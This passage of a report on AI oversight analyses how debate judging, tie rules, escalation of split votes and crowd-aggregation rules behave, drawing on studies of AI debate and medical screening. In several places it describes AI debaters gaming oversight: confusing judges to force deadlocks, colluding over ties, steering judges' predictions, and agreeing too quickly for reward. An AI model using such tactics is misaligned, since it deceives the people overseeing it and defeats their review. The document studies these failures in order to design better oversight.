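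A stricter voting rule makes it easier for a debater to block a verdict by confusing the judges. If an honest debater has an 80% chance of convincing each of five judges, it gets at least four votes 74% of the time. If its opponent confuses the judges enough to lower that chance to 60%, the honest debater gets at least four votes only 34% of the time, although it still wins a simple majority 68% of the time.

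The developer could throw out undecided debates instead of scoring them as ties. But if training then compares a debater's remaining results only with one another, the debater gains by confusing the judges in debates it is about to lose. A debater that wins 20 out of 100 debates and gets half of its 80 losses thrown out raises its win rate from 20% to 33%, or 20 out of 60.

Punishing both debaters for a tie creates another problem, because it gives them a shared interest in avoiding one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* mentions that a negative reward for inconclusive debates could lead debaters to collude at the expense of accuracy. If each debater loses 1 point for a tie, their combined score is higher when somebody wins, so one of them might hold back an objection that would make the verdict less clear.

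Other scoring rules could instead make the debaters collude to keep the judge undecided. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to its answer. The two scores add up to −2.64 when the judge is split 80–20, and to a higher total, −2, at 50–50. The human debaters competed for places on a leaderboard and had little reason to care about the total, but two copies of one AI model trained on the same scores might learn to raise it.

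Some ties are harmless. Irving and Askell expect ties to be common between strong, honest debaters, since both would give the true answer and neither could gain by disputing it. A developer who penalises ties therefore has to distinguish ties where the debaters agreed from ties where the judges could not decide.

Irving and colleagues have a better way to handle questions that are too hard. They would let a debater answer that nobody can tell, and reward it only if it successfully argues this. Simply confusing the judges wouldn't be enough, because that doesn't prove nobody can tell. In the vacation debate, one side could claim that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To rebut this, the other would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. Similarly, a debater could claim that a board game will last too long to settle in 100 moves, and then prove it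 by delaying defeat for that long.

But if judges accept claims of ignorance too readily, a debater's best strategy will be to argue that nobody can ever know anything. Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if debaters kept claiming ignorance. Developers might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance but didn't, if its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

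### Who carries the burden of proof

Another option is to count a deadlock against the side that makes the claim. If the panel could not decide, the opponent would get +1 and the debater arguing that the patch is safe would get −1. That debater could no longer gain by confusing the judges, because a deadlock would be as bad for it as a loss.

Its opponent, however, gains much more. An opponent with a 20% chance of winning expects −0.6, so forcing a deadlock, now worth +1, is an improvement of 1.6, compared with 0.6 when a tie is worth 0.

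A burden of proof also puts honest debaters at a disadvantage when their case takes a long time to make. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* calls a question unfair if one side needs much more complex arguments than the other. Suppose the patch is safe only if twelve separate parts of the program are safe. The honest debater has to show that all twelve are, which it cannot do if each turn can establish only one fact and it has fewer than twelve turns. Its opponent need only avoid helping, but can also stall by pointing to an apparent problem that takes several turns to explain away.

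Even perfect judges would deadlock on some questions. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd number of ten hidden coins show heads, and the debaters can reveal only nine of them. The judge's belief stays at 50% throughout, since the coin still hidden could change the answer. A burden of proof would produce a verdict against the claimant, although nobody has learned whether the claim is true.

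Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran into a related difficulty in debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. To the judge, it looked much like a long honest argument whose opponent insisted that there must be a mistake somewhere. Both arguments lose if deadlocks go against the claimant, and both win if a claim stands until somebody finds the error. Declaring a tie avoids rewarding the wrong one but leaves the question unanswered.

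The honest arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two such arguments, and each already had around 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step for the honest side to win it. An argument with 60 independent steps, each 99% certain, is only 55% certain overall, so a judge who asks for proof beyond reasonable doubt would reject it. A company might accept this rejection for a single release, but debaters trained under such a rule would learn to avoid true claims that take a long time to prove.

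### Dropping disputed comparisons from training data

Developers already abstain when they prepare preference data, by removing comparisons on which raters disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a reward-model project, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better output, and another 23% because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific.

One reason to withhold a verdict is that close judgments are unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the stronger preferences. With so few comparisons, the gap between these rates could be luck, but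 neither rate is high for people repeating their own judgments.

Filtering by agreement also changes which preferences the reward model learns. Suppose three raters judge each comparison and the developer keeps only the unanimous ones. If 95% of people prefer one answer, the comparison is kept 86% of the time. If 70% do, it is kept 37% of the time, and in 93% of those cases the raters have all picked the more popular answer. Across many such comparisons, a 70–30 preference appears in the reward model's training data as 93–7. Even a comparison that divides people equally is kept a quarter of the time, with a unanimous label determined by chance.

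Hard and value-laden comparisons are dropped from the data most often. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that this excludes genuinely complex cases. The trained system will still meet such cases, and removing them from the data doesn't teach it to hold back. It will instead act according to how the reward model generalizes from easier cases.

Training can push a system towards responses that a reward model scores unreliably. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model scored version 12 of a chatbot above the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that training had moved the chatbot towards responses for which the reward model had low confidence. Filtering didn't cause this failure, but it can also leave a reward model unreliable on some responses.

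The same team ran the most direct test of whether filtering out disputed pairs helps. Three people rated each pair of responses for how engaging they were. The researchers trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all the ratings including conflicting ones, or on one randomly chosen rating per pair, then tested them on unanimous pairs. One kind of reward model scored 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% respectively, compared with 66.8% before training. A second kind's three scores also differed by less than a point. On this evidence, dropping disputed pairs does little to improve reward models, although the researchers caution that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than matters of taste.

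Agreement mattered more in the test data. The first kind of model barely improved with training when scored against one randomly chosen rating per pair, though it gained four points on unanimous pairs. The researchers blame the small improvement on noise in the single ratings and recommend testing on unanimous pairs, but such a test cannot show how a model handles disputed pairs. If the unanimous pairs were also part of the larger test, the gain on them should have raised the overall score, so the model may have become slightly worse on the rest.

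Developers can filter raters instead of cases. *Users as Annotators* (2025) ranks users by how attentive they seem and, in one experiment, keeps the top 80%. The best cut-off varied with the setting, since a lenient one lets in careless ratings and a strict one leaves too little data. Developers can also correct suspect labels and keep the comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps a label if two reward models agree with it and otherwise reverses it. In a check, people agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. With a single older reward model as the filter, the figures were 69% and 57%. Reversing a label is reasonable when the original rater made a mistake, but when she simply wanted something different, it replaces her preference with its opposite.

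Ghafouri and colleagues would first check whether each rater gives the same answer when a question is repeated. A rater who doesn't may have no real opinion, and the developer can discard her ratings or give them less weight. But a rater who consistently disagrees with the majority has a preference that belongs in the data. In their experiments, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of filter can therefore determine what the system learns to treat as harmful, though these results don't establish that the new verdicts are better.

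A consistency check will miss one kind of false disagreement. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass the check and keep disagreeing until somebody rewrites the instructions.

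## Sending split cases to further review

A developer can send a disputed case to further review instead of dropping it. A cheap first panel judges every case, and those that meet some trigger, usually a split vote, go to a second stage. That stage may use more judges of the same kind, a specialist, or another round of argument about the disputed point. A retrial after a hung jury is a crude version of this, because the second jury knows no more than the first did.

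### The arithmetic of a second stage

Suppose three judges vote on every case and each is independently right 80% of the time. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%. They split in the other 48%, which go to an expert who is right 95% of the time. Overall accuracy is

0.512 + 0.48 × 0.95 = 96.8%,

compared with 89.6% for a simple majority of the three judges.

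Two-stage review is even more accurate than sending every case to the expert. When three independent judges agree, they are right 98.5% of the time, slightly more often than the expert would be on those cases. It can also be cheaper, averaging $78 a case if the expert charges $100 and each judge charges $10.

A company without an expert can send split cases to two more ordinary judges and go with the majority of all five. This is right 94.2% of the time, the same as if all five had voted on every case, because two more votes can't overturn a 3–0 result. It uses an average of 3.96 judges per case instead of five.

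The weak point in the calculation is the expert's 95% accuracy, because cases that split a panel are probably harder than most. If the expert is right on only 85% of them, overall accuracy falls to 92.0%, and at 80% the expert does not improve accuracy. A company should test its expert on cases that have divided a panel.

Adding senior people isn't always the best use of a small staff. Abramowitz and colleagues simulated a second tier of chairs who decide how much weight to give each reviewer. Having more than one chair rarely helped, adding a reviewer was often more useful, and a poor chair could be worse than having none.

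### When the first panel agrees and is wrong

Reviewing only split votes misses errors that every judge makes. Suppose one question in ten contains a trap, on which each judge is right only 10% of the time but the expert is still right 95% of the time. All three judges fall for the trap in 73% of these cases, and they split in 27%. The expert sees a smaller share of the traps than of the ordinary questions, even though the judges need the most help on the traps. Two-stage review gets only 26% of the traps right, and 15% of all unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with 1.5% without the traps.

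Training can make this worse. Consider a debater with a false answer that the expert would accept only 5% of the time. If it convinces each judge with probability p, its chance of winning is

p³ + 3p(1 − p) × 0.05.

Raising p from 50% to 60% adds 9 points to that chance, and raising it from 80% to 90% adds 21. Under a simple majority of three judges, the same increases would add 15 and 8 points. Escalation gives a dishonest debater a strong reason to persuade the last doubting judge, because unanimous cases never reach the expert.

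The usual fix is to send the expert a random sample of unanimous cases as well. In 1,000 cases from the example, the judges agree on 541 and are wrong on 80 of those. An expert who audited one in ten of the unanimous cases would review 54 and disagree with the panel on about 10. Without traps, the expert would disagree on about 3. An audit this small corrects hardly any errors directly, but over several thousand cases it would show the developer that unanimous verdicts had become unreliable.

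Audits have limits. Most of the 3 disagreements in the trap-free case would be the expert's mistakes, so somebody has to check the expert's objections before acting on them. A developer also needs about 300 audits in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. And an expert who falls for the same trap as the judges will confirm their mistake.

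Rare audits are a weak deterrent in training. A debater that fools all three judges keeps its win about 90% of the time if the expert audits one case in ten. If a win scores 1 and an ordinary loss 0, the penalty for being caught has to be about 9.5 before the trick scores no better on average than losing. Honest debaters would occasionally suffer that penalty too, when the expert is wrong.

UK AISI also points out that people who audit a stream of nearly faultless cases find it hard to stay attentive. Mixing in some cases with known errors would help, and would show how many errors the auditors miss.

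### Two readers and an arbitrator

Breast-cancer screening is the best-measured example of people escalating split cases, because later diagnoses show which decisions were wrong. In many European programmes, two readers examine each mammogram. If they disagree about recalling the woman for more tests, the case goes to discussion or to an arbitrator. Some centres also review cases where both readers want a recall.

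Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, studied 487,118 women in Norway. Two radiologists scored each mammogram independently, and they disagreed about 7.4% of the women. Radiologists recalled a quarter of that group after consensus discussions, and 697 of the recalled women had cancer, which was 23% of all the cancers the screening found. In each of these cases, one of the two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious.

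Two British audits found similar patterns. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) covered two screening rounds around Coventry, where a third reader settled disagreements. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) covered one unit in Northern Ireland over two years.

| Programme | Disagreements | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 35,818 | 25% | 7.9% |
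| Coventry area | 5,635 | 27% | 8.4% |
| Northern Ireland | 815 | 38% | 12.8% |

Few of the women whom arbitrators send home turn out to have had a visible cancer. In *Does arbitration work?*, Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021) traced 829 such cases at a hospital trust in Shropshire. Eleven of the women had a cancer in the same breast at their next screening.

In the Norwegian programme, 911 women developed an interval cancer, one that appears between screenings. Both radiologists had passed 81% of these women, so their cases never reached the consensus discussion. The discussion had dismissed another 13%. Many of these cancers may have been impossible to see at the time. Even reviewers who know about the later diagnosis find signs of the cancer in only 20–25% of cases when they look back at the earlier mammogram.

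The radiologists' disagreements remained informative after discussion had settled them. Women dismissed after a consensus discussion had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom both radiologists had passed. In nine in ten of the dismissed cases, the radiologists had initially split. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest more personalised follow-up. A company could similarly monitor a patch released after a split vote more closely than a patch that every judge approved.

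Danish figures suggest that split cases are hard even for the second stage. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, arbitrators caught 91.2% of the cancers that reached them but cleared only 52.5% of the healthy women. First readers, who saw every mammogram, cleared 97.7%. The arbitrators' rate was lower because they saw only the healthy women whose mammograms had already worried somebody, not because they were worse readers.

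The trigger also depends on the readers working separately. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* suggests that second readers who can see the first reader's decision sometimes copy it, especially when the decision is to recall. The copied recalls look like agreement, so they skip arbitration and more healthy women come back for tests.

### AI as one of the readers

Several programmes have tried using AI as one of the two readers. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues simulated this in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), using records from 115,973 women at five British services. Replacing the second reader with AI cut total reading time by 32% but increased arbitration work by 60%. Before arbitration, the human and AI together flagged about 18% more cancers than two humans had.

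Most of this advantage disappeared when real arbitrators took part. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases drawn from a sample of 50,000 women in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. After arbitration, one human reader and AI found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.6 for two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance. Both arrangements cleared about 97% of healthy women.

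The arbitrators had overruled many correct warnings. With AI as the second reader, at least one reader flagged about 473 of the 723 cancers found at screening or later, and the arbitrators dismissed about 117 of those, or 25%. With two human readers, they dismissed about 56 of 403 flagged cancers, or 14%. The loss was greatest among cancers missed at the original screening. The first reader or the AI flagged 124 of these, and the arbitrators recalled only 31.

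Further review can save a correct dissent only if the reviewers can recognise that it is correct. Warren and colleagues examined 93 cancers for which the AI had correctly advised a recall and the arbitrators overruled it. In 36 of the 84 cases where they could check the location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to doubt it. In 24 others it had marked only the cancer. The AI gave no reasons or confidence score, and it didn't use earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators often relied on.

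The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. Recalling everyone the AI flagged, without arbitration, would have found more cancers but led to far more needless tests.

The volume of escalated cases can also change suddenly. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI alongside normal screening at two services, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The developers had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016, and both the equipment and the women being screened had changed since. They had to reset the threshold after about two weeks. A company that escalates AI-written code could see a similar jump after switching to a new model.

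#### Checking the cases that both readers passed

AI can also look for errors that all the human judges make. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI reader to the usual two radiologists in screening 15,356 women in Germany. Any mammogram that the AI rated highest-risk went to a consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had passed it. This added 861 cases to the meetings, led to 149 more recalls, and found 10 cancers in addition to the radiologists' 105.

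That is one extra cancer for every 86 extra cases discussed. A random audit of the cases that both radiologists passed would have had to cover about 1,400 of them to find one of those ten. But the AI missed 13 cancers that a radiologist caught, including four of an aggressive type. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a less aggressive type. Only a random audit can find errors that the people and the AI share, so a developer would want some random audits as well as some review of cases the AI flags.

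In a larger German programme, AI warned radiologists when they read a suspicious mammogram as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the warning appeared in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

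Whether AI improves screening seems to depend on how the programme uses it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined 13 studies covering 1.03 million screenings and found almost no difference between screening with AI and ordinary double reading in cancers detected or women recalled. Sweden's randomised MASAI trial did better by using AI to choose how many people read each mammogram. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader. Detection rose from 5.1 to 6.1 per 1,000 women, while the false-positive rate stayed at 1.5% and the radiologists' workload fell by 44%. Cases were given a second human reader based on the AI's estimate of risk, before anybody had disagreed.

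### Splitting the work by confidence

The first stage can be an AI system alone, with people deciding only the cases where it is unsure. Bridgers and colleagues described this approach in 2024 and published the full experiment in 2025. Their AI system checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When 62% or fewer agreed, in effect a split among 50 copies of one judge, the majority verdict of several people replaced the AI's.

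People were right 80.6% of the time overall, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. Bridgers and colleagues chose the 62% threshold for counting the AI as unsure because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

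Showing people the AI's search results and quotations from its sources raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict didn't help, because people followed the AI when it was wrong. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. This suggests that a second stage of any kind should receive the evidence but not the first panel's votes.

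A broader test was much less encouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar methods on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception, with more than 420 people and the model GPT-5-mini. They set the thresholds on separate questions. The best combination was right 69.3% of the time and the AI alone 68.9%, a difference of four correct answers out of 952.

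A perfect trigger would have produced a larger gain, raising accuracy to 77.8%, because the people's majority was right and the AI wrong in 8.9% of cases. But the AI's confidence didn't identify those cases. On the deception-detection tasks, confidence didn't indicate at all whether the AI was right, so an overseer who relied on it would get no warning in the situation that matters most for safety. The participants were not specialists and the model was small, so experts or another model might give different results.

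### Narrowing the dispute

The second stage can also try to shrink the disagreement before anyone rules on it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published a protocol for this in July 2026. It starts with two AI consultants that have independently given different answers to a question. In each round:

1. Each consultant reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise, step or smaller question on which the disagreement depends.
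2. It revises its confidence in the two answers.
3. It keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.

The exchange stops when the consultants agree, or after five rounds. A weaker judge then reads the transcript and answers the question. Unlike debaters, the consultants may change sides and are told to find the right answer together.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions where exactly one of two consultants was right at first. They used two pairs of consultants and two weak AI judges.

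| Method | Right |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent explanations | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger consultant's first answer | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. But a developer who knew which consultant was usually better could have done slightly better than collaboration by ignoring the discussion and trusting that consultant. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on questions where each consultant was right about half the time. Collaboration then averaged 58.8% and debate 42.4%, so the discussion brought out some information that neither consultant's record contained.

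The judge contributed very little. In the runs that Jiang and colleagues analysed for this, the consultants agreed in 607 of 619 cases, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of those. The protocol is meant to leave a weak judge with one small point to check, but the judge almost never had to check anything. The results mainly measure how often two AI systems persuade each other of the right answer, and in nearly four cases out of ten they agreed on a wrong one. On the hardest set of questions, judges reached the right answer only 38% of the time with one pair of consultants, compared with 57% when they read two independent explanations.

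False agreement is especially harmful in a system that escalates splits, because it hides the disagreement that would trigger further review. The developer should record the consultants' first answers and treat the case as disputed even if they later agree. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest. They have not used the protocol in training, where two systems could learn that agreeing quickly earns a reward. With a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

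#### Trying it with people

The protocol resolves disagreements between AI systems, so adapting it to a divided panel of people would take several changes. Each judge would first have to vote privately and write down a reason. Somebody would then have to find a crux that both sides accept, meaning a point that would change a side's votes if that side turned out to be wrong about it. In the patch case, the crux might be whether any of the passed tests ran the code that handles passwords. An engineer could check this in minutes, and none of the five programmers would need to understand the whole program.

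The number of people on each side would matter more in a panel than it does between two consultants, because dissenters in panels often give in to the majority. One person from each side should therefore argue the point, and the others should vote again in private. The panel must also be allowed to finish without agreeing. A fair test of this method would include questions that most people get wrong at first, and would compare it with sending the split case to an expert.

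Looking for the crux would be useful even if no judge changed their mind. It would show whether the judges disagree about a fact, the meaning of the question or what they want, and only the first calls for an expert.

### When no reviewer is more right

If the five programmers agree that the patch carries a small risk of a data leak but disagree about whether to accept that risk, a security expert can't settle the matter. She may know the size of the risk better than they do and should correct any mistake they make about it, but her willingness to accept it is only one more preference. If she makes the final decision, the company adopts her values because she knows more about code.

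A stronger AI reviewer has no more authority to settle a split case. Bridgers and colleagues observe that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI on questions of human preference.

More judges can help if the aim is to find out what a larger group wants. By Condorcet's theorem, a larger random sample of the program's users is more likely to have the same majority view as all users. The second panel should then resemble the users, who may be nothing like the programmers on the first panel. Even a perfect survey doesn't establish that the majority is entitled to impose the risk on everyone else. Where possible, the company could let each customer choose whether to install the patch.

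When a decision needs a single answer, someone accountable to the people affected should have the last word. That person should usually set a general policy rather than rule on each split. Breast screening works somewhat like this. Lehnen and colleagues' third reader found 10 more cancers but also caused 149 more recalls, most of them for healthy women. Radiologists can't tell from skill alone whether that trade-off is worthwhile. After consulting the women it invites, a screening programme can decide how many false alarms it will accept for each additional cancer found, and leave arbitrators to judge what each mammogram shows.

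## What the pattern of votes reveals

An expert can settle a disagreement about facts but not one about values, so whoever runs a panel needs to know which kind they have before escalating it. A 3–2 count doesn't show which kind it is. The person running the panel can learn more from the votes if they also know how the judges expected their colleagues to vote, or how the same judges have voted before.

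### Answers that are more popular than expected

Most people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is the big city they have heard of. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg lose the vote. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that lets such a minority win:

1. Each person votes yes or no.
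2. Each person predicts what percentage of people will vote yes.
3. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets a larger share of the vote than people predicted on average.

People who think Philadelphia is the capital expect almost everyone to agree with them. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia. The average predicted "yes" vote is therefore very high, the actual "yes" vote is lower, and "no" wins.

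The same could happen with the patch that three judges approved because of a misleading list of passed tests. Those three might predict 90% approval. The two sceptics know how persuasive such lists are, so they might predict 70%. The average prediction is 82%, but only 60% of the panel approved, so the surprisingly popular answer is that the patch is unsafe.

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by imagining two worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between the two. The actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than the average prediction. The correct answer always gets more votes in the world where it is correct than in the other, so predictions that allow for both worlds underestimate its share of the vote.

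Asking judges how confident they are doesn't achieve the same thing. Prelec and colleagues prove this with simplified versions of two questions, answered by ideal reasoners. The second question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
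| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are identical for both questions, so no formula that uses only those could get both right. But people predicted many more yes votes about Philadelphia than about the other question, whatever the true answer was.

In experiments with 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on questions about state capitals but only 14% on general trivia. The experiments also included dermatologists who judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals who estimated the prices of paintings. Most art professionals assume that an unfamiliar work is cheap, so a majority recognised a $100,000 work as expensive only about 10% of the time, even though the average professional did so 30% of the time. The surprisingly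 popular rule removed this bias by requiring only about a quarter of the votes to call a work expensive.

#### Where the rule stops helping

The proof assumes a very large number of people who reason perfectly and know how the vote would go in each possible world. Their combined evidence must also point to the right answer. If all five programmers trust the misleading tests, none of them has any reason to predict that the others will be fooled.

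Forecasts are a harder test, because no minority already knows the answer. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared the rule with majority voting on sports and elections:

| Forecasts | Majority right | Surprisingly popular right |
|---|---|---|
| American football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| American football, top fifth on a knowledge quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
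| 2018 US elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 2018 US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 2018 US elections, top scorers on a quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better than the majority when people had shown they knew the subject, but the differences are small enough to be luck. In an earlier football study, Lee, Danileiko and Vi reported that the rule got 170 of 256 games right, about the same as the majority (*Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”*). In one game, 22% of people picked the Cleveland Browns, while the average prediction was that 20% would. The rule therefore chose the Browns, who lost.

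That kind of mistake is a serious problem for a panel of five, where each vote moves the approval rate by 20 percentage points. Suppose a claim is true, each judge has a 70% chance of approving it, and the average prediction is 61%. A very large panel would get the right answer, since 70% is more than 61%. A panel of five needs at least four approvals to exceed 61%, which happens 52.8% of the time. A simple majority of the same panel would be right 83.7% of the time.

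For AI judges, a developer can estimate the predictions from how often the models have agreed on past questions. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that, in their mathematical model, the right answer's expected margin is no larger under this version of the rule than under majority voting. They argue that AI models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people. But their main proof assumes that the models' errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. Kohli's nine models were far from meeting that assumption, since together they were worth only two independent votes.

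A debater could also learn to manipulate the judges' predictions. If it warns them that most people will fall for its opponent's argument, they may predict more votes for the opponent. The debater's own answer then needs fewer votes to be surprisingly popular. This would be a form of judge hacking, and nobody has tested how well it works. The rule seems more useful for flagging split cases for review than for deciding them.

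### Agreement between groups that usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, looks at how people have voted in the past. Users write notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm, which predicts rater u's rating of note n as

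r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful. The rater term i_u measures how lenient the rater is, and the note term i_n measures how helpful the note is to people of any viewpoint. The viewpoint term f_u · f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm learns whichever viewpoints best account for differences in how people vote, so nobody labels the sides in advance.

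Only the note term, i_n, decides the outcome. In the original version, X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings. The algorithm also penalises large note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint terms, so it attributes as much of the voting as it can to viewpoint.

Suppose 80 of 100 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other. One note gets helpful ratings from 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one, for a total of 74. Another gets them from 70% of each camp, for a total of 70. A simple count favours the first note. If we ignore the penalties and place the camps at equal distances from a neutral midpoint, the model predicts that a neutral rater would have a 50% chance of rating the first note helpful and a 70% chance of rating the second helpful, so the second note gets the higher note term.

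#### How well it works

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter (now X) surveyed users about misleading posts. Notes chosen by this kind of algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with the post. Notes chosen by the previous rule, which required 84% of raters to find a note helpful, made them 22% less likely to agree. But the researchers had used that survey to choose their algorithm, which may have made it look better than it was. In a later survey, the reduction was 26%, although that survey included notes that scored too low to publish.

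Republicans rated the chosen notes about 10 points more helpful than notes chosen by other methods, and Democrats about 3 points more, so the notes appealed to both sides. The surveys didn't measure how often the notes were correct.

The algorithm can only find agreement across the divisions it represents, and X's version has a single viewpoint axis. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

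Those unpublished notes had low note terms even when Andreou and Sirivianos included both axes, so some may have been less helpful. But X's single-axis model records them as unpopular notes with little polarisation, even though people at one end of the second axis liked them. A developer who used this model on judges in an oversight protocol could mistake a division over risk for a weak argument.

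X's method of choosing raters may also have weakened the disagreement that the algorithm needs. From September 2022, users could write notes only after their ratings had matched the eventual verdict often enough. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Elon Musk bought the company that October, so the new rule may not be the only cause. Existing raters shifted more than newcomers, which is some evidence that they were adapting to the rule.

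Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more weight to raters whose votes are predictable once a model has accounted for their leniency and viewpoint. This reduces the influence of people who vote erratically, but not of someone who always disagrees with the majority in the same way. The method therefore separates random errors from stable disagreement, but a judge who falls for the same trick every time is also predictable, so she would keep her influence too.

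#### Using it with AI judges

The original algorithm ignored raters with fewer than 10 ratings and notes with fewer than five. A company could learn a lot about viewpoints from a pool of people who each judge hundreds of debates during training, but it can't learn much from five programmers who meet once to judge a patch.

For factual questions, agreement between camps is useful evidence only if the camps, like the members of any jury, tend to make different mistakes.

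For questions about values, an answer that both sides accept may be the best available. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that used the same model to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could both support. But many questions have no such answer. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published only about 11% of notes. When the two camps want opposite things, the algorithm leaves the question undecided, and somebody still has to choose a policy.

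### When everyone agrees

In the Sanhedrin, the high court of Talmudic law, a defendant facing the death penalty went free if every judge voted to convict. *When Consensus Acquits*, a 2026 paper by Torun Dewan of the London School of Economics, offers an explanation. Dewan supposes that somebody powerful may have captured the court and dictated its verdict. A captured court convicts unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty, so a single vote to acquit is evidence that the judges were free to disagree.

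Applied to AI oversight, the model has n judges who are each independently right with probability p, and a share λ of panels that are captured and always approve. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable a given vote is if the claim is true than if it is false. When k judges approve and at least one objects,

L(k) = (p / (1 − p))^(2k − n).

When all of them approve, the panel may be honest or captured, so

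L(n) = [(1 − λ)pⁿ + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ].

Suppose a claim is true half the time, five honest judges are each right 70% of the time, and 5% of panels are captured. For a 4–1 approval, L is (0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7, so the claim is true with probability 12.7/13.7 = 92.7%. For a 5–0 approval,

L = (0.95 × 0.168 + 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.00243 + 0.05) = 4.0,

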